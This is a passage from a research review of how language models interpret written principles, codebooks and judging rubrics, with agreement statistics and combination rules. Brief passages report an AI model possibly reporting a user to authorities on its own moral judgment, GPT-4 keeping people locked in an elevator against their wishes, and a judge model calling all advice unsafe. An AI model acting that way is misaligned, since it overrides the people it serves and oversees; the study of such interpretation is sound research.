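| Reversed: "Select the less concise response" | 70% | 30% | The model votes the same way whatever the rule |

Model K gained six points from the principle, but it also gained five from a rule about colours, and reversing the principle hardly changed its votes. Model L seems to respond to the principle's meaning. Its score holds up when the principle is paraphrased, falls to the baseline with an irrelevant rule, and falls far below the baseline when the principle is reversed.

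The shuffled version separates the two less well. Model L keeps two thirds of its gain, perhaps because "concise" and "more" are enough to guess the rule. Shuffling is more useful when word order changes the meaning, as in "prefer accuracy to brevity". Reversal is also imperfect, since a model may understand a reversed rule and still not follow it, as GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have done. For a paraphrase, a person normally has to judge whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

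Henneking and Beger's unrelated constitution, described earlier, was a control that used irrelevant text. Most of the evidence from controls comes from other tasks, in which researchers changed the instructions or definitions that a model was supposed to apply.

### Instructions that did not describe the task

The best-known early study, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" follows from a report that nobody has found any yet. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task such as judging sentiment, some put an unrelated remark about fish stock between the two sentences, and some contained no instruction.

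Most models that learned from a few labelled examples did as well with the unrelated remark as with a proper instruction, including GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). T0++, a model trained on a wide range of written instructions, got no examples. It scored 78% both when the prompt asked the right question and when it asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

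The answer words mattered more than the instructions. In one comparison, ALBERT, a small model, learned from 32 examples to answer "yes" when one sentence followed from another and "no" when it did not. Its median accuracy was 22 points higher than when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped. The results made Webson and Pavlick doubt that models use instructions as people do. They argued that the models could not simply be ignoring the prompts, at least as a full explanation, because prompts with no instruction did much worse.

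Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested the earlier assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. They recruited online workers, each of whom saw only one test item before the control questions. With an unrelated remark about Middle English between the two sentences, the workers scored 79%, about the same as T0++ at 83% and GPT-4 at 75%. Without a useful instruction, the workers apparently guessed that they should compare the sentences.

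People differed from most of the models when the instruction was misleading. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question. They scored 0% on the original task because the researchers had picked sentences for which the two tasks have different answers. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the original task, which means they ignored the question. Across all the misleading instructions, though, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, and its results varied widely from one instruction to another.

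A good score with an irrelevant rule is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstands principles. Someone given two chatbot answers and a rule about colours will probably just pick the better answer, and a model may do the same. The reversed rule is a more revealing control, because a reader who follows it has to vote differently.

### Definitions against the ordinary sense of a word

Many principles depend on a familiar word, such as "polite" or "harmful", that the author may intend in a special sense. Political scientists face the same problem when they sort news reports into categories, so they write codebooks that define each category and give rules for borderline cases. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium counts a rally in support of a person as a protest, but the CAMEO codebook excludes these rallies. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will give both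 projects the same labels.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this on two small open models. In one test they added a note to a category saying that it did not apply to texts that mention elephants, and added a remark about elephants to the text. A model that follows the codebook should drop the category only when both additions are present. Both models did poorly. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as LABEL_1, or swapped the names between definitions. One of them, Mistral-7B, put a passage on education spending under a welfare category whose definition excludes education. With the clarifications and examples removed, it did better when given only the category names than when given names and definitions.

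Later studies measured how much the definitions contribute. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models classify what one political actor did to another. The distinctions can be fine. Announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest, and ending one after negotiations is a concession. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633.

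He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, which left its meaning unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, but 21.2% of the individual labels did. When they gave the categories neutral names, models with short definitions scored 0.566 against the renamed categories, compared with 0.152 for models that had only labelled examples. Models can therefore use a definition when the category's name is uninformative. But when the researchers swapped familiar names between definitions, scores fell to between 0.064 and 0.191. The prompts still contained some of the original names, which may explain part of that fall.

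Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a similar swap on the three datasets that Halterman and Keith prepared. The middle columns of the table show scores with the correct codebook, here weighted by how common each category is. The last two columns show the share of texts for which the model followed the swapped definition and the share for which it kept the original label. For the remaining texts, it did neither.

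| Texts | Model | Names only | With codebook | Followed swapped definition | Kept original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.658 | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.404 | 3.2% | 30.3% |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.664 | 0.652 | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.591 | 0.704 | 24.5% | 45.0% |
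| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

On the US protests, the codebook did not improve either model's scores, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" were informative enough. The scores of about 0.66 there are weak evidence about the definitions. On the Pakistani data, the codebook raised both models' scores by about 0.1, but they still kept the original label more often than they followed the swapped definition. The larger model followed swapped definitions more often than Mistral on two datasets and never on the third, although its swap figures come from only 200 texts and one rearrangement per dataset, while Mistral's come from 1,000 texts and ten rearrangements.

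Training the models on human-labelled texts did not fix this. In all six combinations of model and dataset that Mishra and colleagues tried, training raised the score with the correct codebook, but it also made the model 5 to 29 points more likely to keep the original label after the definitions were swapped. It reliably increased adherence to the swapped definitions in only one combination, by two points. An interpreter trained on the judges' past choices could likewise reproduce more of them while depending less on the principles. Examples in the prompt worked better. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled them to match the swapped definitions, scores measured against those definitions rose by 0.11 to 0.40.

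Swapping is admittedly an odd test. A person who found the definition of a protest under the heading "mobilize" might assume a printing error, and He and colleagues did not test the swapped codebook on human coders. Both studies also used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest systems of 2026. But Casanova and colleagues found a related pattern without any swapping. They asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how close its explanation came to the definition behind each dataset. Models labeled a dataset more accurately when their explanation was closer to its definition, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation stayed positive when the models were given the definition. A principle may therefore score well with one model partly because of the concept that model already had.

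### Words with a meaning only models share

Conversely, a word can affect models in ways that its ordinary meaning doesn't explain. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* while teaching an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. A language model represents each word or word fragment with a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added an embedding for the invented word, starting with a copy of an unrelated existing word's embedding. Each training example was a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the invented word in the gap, and then a one-sentence reply. Training adjusted only the new embedding until the word produced such replies.

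They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, which calls for short answers. It offered "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possible, and also "lack". This last synonym puzzled them, because "lack" has little to do with brevity and shares no word fragments with a term such as "laconic" that might have explained it. But when they asked the original Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training replies averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" alone closed about 65% of the gap between the original length and the training length.

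Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They found them using a paraphrase control they call plug-in evaluation, in which the model supplies a paraphrase and the model's behaviour shows whether that paraphrase works. They repeated it for seven concepts, scoring each substitute by how far it moved the original model toward the training examples. The invented words covered 92% of the distance on average, longer descriptions drawn from the model's own answers covered 83%, and the best single synonyms covered 39%.

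The synonyms are hard to predict from a dictionary. For long replies Gemma suggested "detailed", which made replies slightly shorter. For flattery it suggested "unrivaled", which covered 25% of the distance, and for wrong answers "tiny", which covered 24%. Asking for "a statement answer" covered 86% of the distance to single-sentence replies, but "a record answer" had no effect, so an unexpected noun alone does not explain the shortening.

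The effect of "lack" carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues also quote a terse tiramisu recipe from Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models come from Google, so the shared meaning may reflect similar training data or methods. The test with "lack" was also informal. Testing models from other companies would show how widely the meaning is shared.

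In theory, a principle could owe its score to a word that affects models in a way people don't notice. Such a word would pass every test of accuracy, because a model's votes decide which candidates survive. Comparing two models would not reveal the effect if both reacted to the word in the same way. A person reading the list would take the word in its ordinary sense.

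## Where two models disagree about a single principle

Most principles probably contain no word with a hidden effect on models, but two models can still vote differently on the same pair. For example, Clifford and colleagues extracted the principle "Select the response that provides more detailed actionable steps" from AlpacaEval. In an invented case, a tenant writes, "My landlord hasn't fixed the heating for two weeks. Is that legal?" Both answers say it probably isn't. Answer A then lists six things to do, in a few words each. Answer B suggests only a written complaint, but supplies the text of the letter, the office to send it to and a deadline to set.

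| Point of disagreement | One interpreter | Another interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Does the principle apply? | No, the tenant asked about the law | Yes, both answers give steps |
| What does "detailed" cover? | The number of steps, so A wins | The information about each step, so B wins |
| How much is enough? | The answers are about even, so neither wins | Any small advantage decides it |
| Which answer does it favour? | B, because the letter is ready to send | A, because the letter is too vague to use |

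The disagreement in the last row may not be about the principle's meaning. Two interpreters can agree on what "detailed" and "actionable" mean and still judge the letter differently, or one of them may miss a line in a long answer. Because an interpreter can only vote for A, B or "does not apply", the results don't show whether the two disagreed about a word or one misread the answer.

The way a model interprets a single word can change what it does. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, there was a deadly virus outside, the city was in lockdown, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 kept the doors shut. It acknowledged that locking people in could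 count as harm, but judged infection to be worse. It gave the same answer after 16 imagined hours of shouting and crying. Someone who took "harm" to mean physical injury by the robot would have let the couple out.

### How often two models cast the same vote

Clifford and colleagues measured two of these four points by having all six models vote on one another's principles. For the 60 plain principles in the sample, they counted how often two models agreed that a principle applied. In those cases, they also measured vote agreement, which is how often the two models favoured the same answer. They also ran the same model repeatedly on the same principles to measure its self-agreement.

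| | Two different models | One model, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on whether the principle applies | 82.8% (± 1.1) | 87.0% (± 2.1) |
| Same answer favoured, when both say it applies | 72.2% (± 2.0) | 80.5% (± 3.2) |

These figures come from the paper's results section and detailed tables. Its abstract gives 73% vote agreement, which matches the figure for principles the team had refined.

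Agreement on whether a principle applies is higher than agreement on direction, partly because it is easier to reach by chance. The principles in the plain constitutions applied to about a sixth of held-out pairs on average. If the sampled principles applied about as often, two models that each picked a random sixth of the pairs would agree just over 70% of the time, mostly on pairs that neither picked. Two models guessing at direction would agree 50% of the time.

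The voting instructions probably moved some disagreement from one row to the other. Clifford and colleagues define "does not apply" to include ties, but their prompt allows that vote only if the rule "truly cannot apply to either text". They also instruct the model to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the answer that fits better overall. In the heating case, an interpreter that rates the answers as equally detailed still has to pick one. Many of these forced votes could go either way, and they all count toward vote agreement.

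Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in how they interpret principles. Different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes, while a single model disagreed with itself on 19.5%. The gap of about eight points gives some support to this conclusion, but about 70% of the disagreement would have occurred without changing the model.

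### Which models disagree

The average also hides large differences between pairs of models. The table gives vote agreement for each pair, in percent.

| | DeepSeek v3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 78.4 | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 | 72.4 | 73.9 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 69.2 | |
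| GPT-5.4-nano | 67.1 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 |

The five lowest agreement rates all involve GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues call the weakest of the six models. Without it, the average rises from 72.2% to 75.1%. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agree 79.9% of the time, close to the average self-agreement of 80.5%, so replacing one with the other seems to change votes about as much as rerunning either.

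Models from the same company do not agree especially often. GPT-4o agrees more often with DeepSeek's model and Google's than with either of OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the highest agreement of any pair on when a principle applies (87.3%), but their votes on what it favours agree less often (73.9%).

The figures for individual pairs are imprecise because each is an average over only three datasets. The 95% interval is about 73% to 87% for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and 49% to 83% for Gemini and GPT-5.4-nano. With three values, an interval of ± 17 points means that agreement typically differed by about seven points between datasets. If some datasets are harder for every pair, the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which pairs agree more. The overall interval of ± 2.0 is probably too narrow as a guide to other models and data, since the 15 pairs share the same six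 models and three datasets.

### Correcting for noise

A simple model can estimate how far two interpreters would agree if their votes did not vary from run to run. Suppose each model has a stable reading of every principle on every pair, but its vote flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Two votes by the same model match if both flip or neither does, so self-agreement is

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

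A self-agreement of 0.805 gives a flip rate of about 11%. Now let $s$ be the share of votes on which the stable readings of two different models match. Where the readings match, the votes match with probability $q$, just as they do for a single model. Where the readings differ, the votes match only if exactly one of them flips, which has probability $1-q$. The observed agreement is therefore

$$o=s\,q+(1-s)(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{o-(1-q)}{2q-1}=\frac{0.722-0.195}{0.61}\approx 0.86$$

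On these assumptions, the models' stable readings match on about 86% of votes and differ on about 14%. The match rate $s$ falls to 80% if vote agreement is at the bottom of its interval and self-agreement is at the top, and rises to 94% if these extremes are reversed.

The formula gives 99% for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, so their readings would be practically identical. That estimate uses the average self-agreement, because Clifford and colleagues don't publish a figure for each model. If these two models repeat their own votes 88% of the time, the formula gives only 89%. For GPT-5.4-nano, it gives about 77%. Noise alone could explain this model's low agreement with the others only if it repeated its own votes about 59% of the time, which is close to what tossing a coin would produce. It may well be noisier than the others, but it probably also interprets some principles differently or applies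 them less competently.

The weakest assumption is that flips are equally likely on every vote. They should be much more common in close cases, such as a pair of equally detailed answers. In an extreme version, a model has a settled reading on 61% of votes and picks at random on the other 39%, which also gives a self-agreement of 80.5%. If both models pick at random on the same cases, the arithmetic again gives 86% agreement, but only on the cases where they have settled readings. Settled disagreements then make up about 8% of all votes. If the models picked at random on unrelated cases, even two with identical settled readings would agree only 69% of the time, less than the 72.2% observed. So in this version, different models must find many of the same cases hard.

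The correction also counts any stable habit of a model as an interpretation of the principle. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models as judges of other models' answers, describes how a preference for whichever answer comes first can skew the majority verdict even over repeated trials. Clifford and colleagues offset this preference by swapping the order of the answers, but other habits, such as favouring longer answers, would remain.

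A model disagrees with itself on a fifth of votes even though Clifford and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero it should always give the most likely answer, though its output can still vary. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, reports that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied between runs at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Clifford and colleagues' voting prompt also lists several principles at once, so a vote on one may depend on which others accompany it.

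### Fifty-six rules and five models

He, Nadeem and colleagues looked at many more cases, using rules that people had written. They took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased each as a requirement. For example, the instruction to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" became a requirement that the response support and encourage these things. Five open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) then judged whether ChatGPT's answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, complied with the rules. The models judged 1,000 conversations under all 56 rules and 5,000 under the rules that caused the most disagreement.

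For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. This sounds worse than it is. If each model independently departs from a common reading with probability $d$, the probability that all five agree is

$$(1-d)^5+d^5$$

With $d=0.13$, five models would be unanimous in about half of cases, and any two would agree in 77%. Under the same formula, five models with the 72.2% vote agreement in Clifford's study would be unanimous in 40% of cases. One model voting five times with 80.5% self-agreement would be unanimous in only 56%. Unanimity is more common than the formula predicts if all the models struggle with the same cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues don't report self-agreement, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the principle and how much from noise.

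A few rules caused far more disagreement than 13% dissent could produce. The most disputed required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". The five models were not unanimous on it in 94% of conversations, about as often as five coin tosses give a mix of heads and tails. The paper by He, Nadeem and colleagues also reports entropy, which measures how divided the votes are. It is 0 bits for a unanimous verdict, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split. The average for this rule was 0.81 bits, which implies that the models split three to two in roughly half of all conversations.

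Their verdicts were not simply random, however. In another experiment, the team gave Qwen2.5 twelve instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from the principles judges use to interpret statutes. Its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed. Even under the instructions that produced the most varied verdicts, the average entropy was only 0.03 bits, the lowest for any rule. Qwen2.5 therefore interpreted the rule consistently, although the panel as a whole did not agree on it.

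The format of the question may explain much of this. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, the answer won't mention equality. The natural vote is "does not apply", but the judges could only say yes or no. One could say that the answer fails to "clearly recognize" the right, and another that it complies because it contains nothing discriminatory. Under Anthropic's original wording, a model picks the better of two answers, but in this version it decides whether a single answer is good enough, so each model has to set its own threshold. Disagreements about whether a rule applies and about how much is enough therefore both appear as disagreements about compliance.

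The models sometimes agreed on rules that can be read in several ways. Two of the rules they disagreed on least were about opposing torture and slavery, and respecting freedoms such as speech and religion. All five models agreed on these rules in about three quarters of conversations or more. The same two rules were among the four on which Qwen2.5's verdicts varied most when the team changed the instructions for interpretation. The models seem to read these rules the same way unless told otherwise.

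### Broad and narrow readings

He, Nadeem and colleagues tested which reading a model adopts by default, using two of the twelve instructions. The "narrow" one tells the model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and not to guess at any intention behind them. The "broad" one tells it to consider what the rule was meant to achieve, even if that means departing from the literal text. Each model judged every conversation with the narrow instruction, with the broad one and with neither. They kept only the cases where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, then checked which of those verdicts matched the one the model gave with neither instruction.

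All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, some more strongly than others. The broad reading dominated entirely on the rule about minimizing existential risks for humanity and the rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security. Most models leaned the other way on the rules about avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" and about not offending any non-western cultural tradition.

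The narrow exceptions may rest on few cases. For the rule on toxicity, no pair of instructions in the twelve-instruction experiment gave an average entropy above 0.04 bits, so Qwen2.5's narrow and broad verdicts conflicted in at most about 4% of conversations. The rule on existential risk produced the most varied verdicts of all 56 rules, so the finding that models interpret it broadly probably rests on many more cases.

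Two models that both read rules broadly could still disagree, since they can have different ideas of what a rule is for. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of the study, Nadeem, He and colleagues connect broad readings to reports that Claude Opus might contact the authorities if it judged a user's conduct "egregiously immoral". Anthropic's constitution included a rule favouring responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and they suggest that reporting a user could be a logical way to follow that rule. The research paper is more cautious and notes that a causal link is difficult to draw.

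### Judges that are consistent on their own

Other recent studies have found models that usually repeat their own verdicts but often contradict one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The study concludes that judges can be "individually consistent yet mutually inconsistent", and that the choice of judge may harm an evaluation more than randomness within one judge. If both percentages count matching pairs of verdicts, as Clifford's do, the noise correction raises agreement between judges to 86%. The match with Clifford's corrected figure is probably a coincidence, since the judges had a different task, but both studies suggest a modest amount of real disagreement that repeated voting would not remove.

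*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement between models depends on the criterion. Six models judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to two kinds of request. The first kind concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and the second concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria. Judges can often agree by chance when nearly all the verdicts on a criterion are the same, so the paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. These are some of the results for English.

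| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the answer safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed well on whether a model had refused a violent request, which is visible in the text. They agreed 73.8% of the time on whether advice was safe, slightly more than the 72.2% in Clifford's study, but the alpha shows that this was no better than chance. Most of the judges called nearly every piece of advice safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. Haiku therefore applied "safe" to the act of advising, while the others apparently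 applied it to the content of the advice. If five judges always agreed and the sixth dissented in about three quarters of cases, raw agreement would be 75%, so one judge may account for most of the disagreement.

When the researchers rephrased the advice without changing its substance, Haiku repeated its safety verdict in about 85% of comparisons and GPT-4o-mini in 99%. But GPT-4o-mini also called every answer safe in all six languages tested. If a model always gives the same verdict, its verdicts will be perfectly consistent whether or not it understands the criterion.

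Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on English answers and their Hindi translations. The judge sometimes took "explanation" to mean giving reasons and sometimes to mean giving supporting evidence. It took "cultural sensitivity" to mean anything from including any cultural reference to avoiding stereotypes. So a single model can interpret the same word differently even when the cases differ only in language.

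Stronger models can disagree about as much, at least on difficult cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 rate answers from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous under the company's published specification of how its models should behave. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

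Their test was harder than most because they wrote the requests to force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. The judges also saw the whole specification, so they may have disagreed about which principle took priority as well as what each one meant. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of the judges found that all five models had broken the specification in 9.7% of cases. When an answer counted as a violation if any one judge objected, the figure rose to 49.4%.

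In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored models on magistrate-level legal tasks and produced nearly identical rankings. On average, two judges put about 96% of pairs of models in the same order. But a ranking combines many verdicts, so judges can disagree about individual answers and still rank the models alike. Similarly, two interpreters might disagree on a quarter of votes but still largely agree on which candidate principles are most accurate, and they would then keep much the same constitution. Clifford's comparison of votes doesn't test whether this happens.

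## How several principles become one verdict

Even if every interpreter cast the same votes, one constitution could still lead to different verdicts, because a plain list of principles doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. For AlpacaEval, Clifford and colleagues extracted principles favouring answers that provide "more detailed actionable steps", use "a list format for clarity" or are "scientifically accurate". Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is a list of six detailed steps, but one is a hot wash, which would shrink the wool. Answer B is two correct sentences about cold water and wool detergent. The principles about steps and lists favour A, and the one about accuracy favours B.

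| Combination rule | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins by two votes to one |
| Priority vote, accuracy ranked highest | B wins, and the other two votes don't count |
| Priority vote, list format ranked highest | A wins |
| No verdict unless the votes are unanimous | Neither answer wins |
| One principle drawn at random | A wins two times out of three |

Majority and priority voting are both forms of weighted voting. Count a vote for A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and "does not apply" as 0, and give each principle $j$ a weight $w_j$. A wins if the following sum is positive, and B wins if it is negative:

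$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

Majority voting gives all $d$ principles the same weight. Priority voting amounts to weights such as 4, 2 and 1, where each principle outweighs all the lower-ranked ones combined. In the jumper case, B wins only if accuracy has more than half the total weight, and the wording of the three principles doesn't determine whether it does.

### Conflicts in real constitutions

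He, Nadeem and colleagues found similar conflicts in the constitutions that developers use to train chatbots. The instruction to be as helpful to the user as possible often clashes with rules about safety. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The developers filtered out many such contradictions, but some remained.

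Courts have ways to resolve conflicts between laws. In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which works like a priority rule. Under another doctrine, if two provisions adopted at the same time truly contradict each other, neither has effect. He, Nadeem and colleagues argue that the training methods for chatbots lack comparable safeguards.

Ranking principles in writing doesn't resolve every conflict either. Asimov's laws are ranked, so a robot must obey orders only where they don't conflict with the law against harming people. The ranking didn't settle the case of the couple in the elevator, because infection and confinement could both count as harm under the same law.

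Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how models combine verdicts they are given. They told six open models, with reasoning switched off, which of two answers did better on each of five criteria. They instructed the models to name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer, and not to invent weights or follow the majority. All six models were right in all 2,855 cases where the criteria did not conflict. In the 1,345 cases where the criteria did conflict, the models wrongly named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

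Many of those choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer both times, it was the one that most criteria favoured. If these models use the criteria at all when answering without reasoning, they apparently go with the majority, even when told not to.

With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicts, so stating a combination rule can work when the votes are already known. It is less reliable when a model also has to read the answers. Given an explicit rule and real answers, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, named a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted.

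### Five combination rules compared

Clifford and colleagues compared five ways of turning the same principles into a verdict. One gives a model the whole list and asks which answer is better. The other four use only the separate votes:

- Majority vote picks the answer with more votes.
- Priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training pairs.
- A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a certain principle favoured A, and learns from the training pairs which questions to ask and in what order.
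- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

These are the average results for unrefined principles over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

| Combination rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Agreement with the model given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole list | 66.4% | 64.5% (± 2.0) | |
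| Boosted trees | 68.8% | 61.3% (± 2.2) | 72.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% (± 1.9) | 73.4% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% (± 2.0) | 71.0% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% (± 3.0) | 67.3% |

The model given the whole list scored higher than majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other. The four rules that use votes did about equally well, apart from the decision tree. Priority vote has a particular weakness because it ranks principles by accuracy and ignores coverage, so one that was right on both of the training pairs it applied to outranks one that was right on 75% of 300 pairs. The ranking also doesn't reflect importance. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring numbered lists matched 73.4% of the AlpacaEval choices where it applied, so priority vote could easily choose the hot-wash answer to the jumper question.

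The model and majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs, and the model was 3.8 points more accurate overall. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. Therefore, only the model was right on 15.2% of all pairs, and only majority vote was right on 11.4%. The model was right in 57% of disagreements, slightly better than chance, compared with 67% of the cases where they agreed.

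### Where the model's extra accuracy comes from

Clifford and colleagues think that a model given the whole list of principles fills the gaps in it from its own preferences. Those preferences can determine which principles matter, supply missing criteria and settle conflicts. If Clifford and colleagues are right, some of the accuracy credited to the constitution comes from an unstated policy of the model. Their prompt allows this, because it asks which response is "better overall" based on the principles.

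The largest gap in the study fits this explanation. On PRISM, GPT-5.4-nano reached 69.3% when it read the whole list of principles, but only 59.0% when it voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. This small model's votes agreed least with those of the other models. If it can't apply the principles reliably one at a time, it is unlikely to apply 30 well at once, so it probably relied on a general sense of which answer people would like. Such a sense can be enough, as it was for GPT-4o on the ordinary AlpacaEval labels.

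But the model could also be using the principles more fully than separate votes allow. A vote records which answer a principle favours, but not by how much. In the jumper case, with separate votes, a slightly neater layout counts as much as advice that would ruin the jumper. A model that reads both answers can consider that difference, although the list doesn't specify how much a serious error should count.

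The model also had more information. Clifford and colleagues' prompt for the final verdict includes the user's question, but their published prompt for votes omits it. One of the PRISM principles favours the answer that "follows instruction format precisely", which is hard to judge without seeing the instruction.

Separate judgments have lost information in other work too. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four models judged how well reference texts supported an answer, a task where taste should matter little. On one dataset, all four were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they judged the answer as a whole than when they broke it into parts. Clifford's procedure divides the standards instead of the answer, so the loss may not be the same.

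Reading all the criteria at once has a drawback too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time in its main experiments to avoid halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each criterion separately and then combined the results with fixed operations, such as a cap on the score of any unsafe answer. Across four datasets, their method's rate of exact matches with reference scores was 0.6 to 6.8 points higher than that of one-step scoring, but another method ranked the answers better on three of the four, as measured by rank correlation. Their approach also shifts some of the interpretation to the choice of operations, which a language model makes for each set of criteria.

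Some of the 3.8-point gap may not come from how the model interprets the principles. The greedy search fits the constitution to majority voting on the training pairs, so majority vote lost 8.8 points on new pairs, while the model lost 1.9. In a separate comparison by Clifford and colleagues, the model led majority vote by 1.4 points with ICAI's ranking and by 3.0 with the greedy search.

Ties could account for much of the rest. The team presented the pairs in both orders, so always giving ties to answer A would be right about half the time. If a fifth of the pairs were tied and the model got 69% of them right, ties alone would produce a gap of 3.8 points.

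A first test would be to run the models on the same pairs without the list of principles. This would cost about $13 for all 18 combinations at Clifford and colleagues' average price per model call. If the models still scored about 64%, their own preferences could explain the result, though they might still have used the list when they had it. A better test would use judgments that the model's preferences can't predict, such as Findeis and colleagues' arbitrary preferences about pets and colours.

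| Test | If the lead comes from the model's own preferences | If it comes from fuller use of the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt without the list | Accuracy stays near 64% | Accuracy falls |
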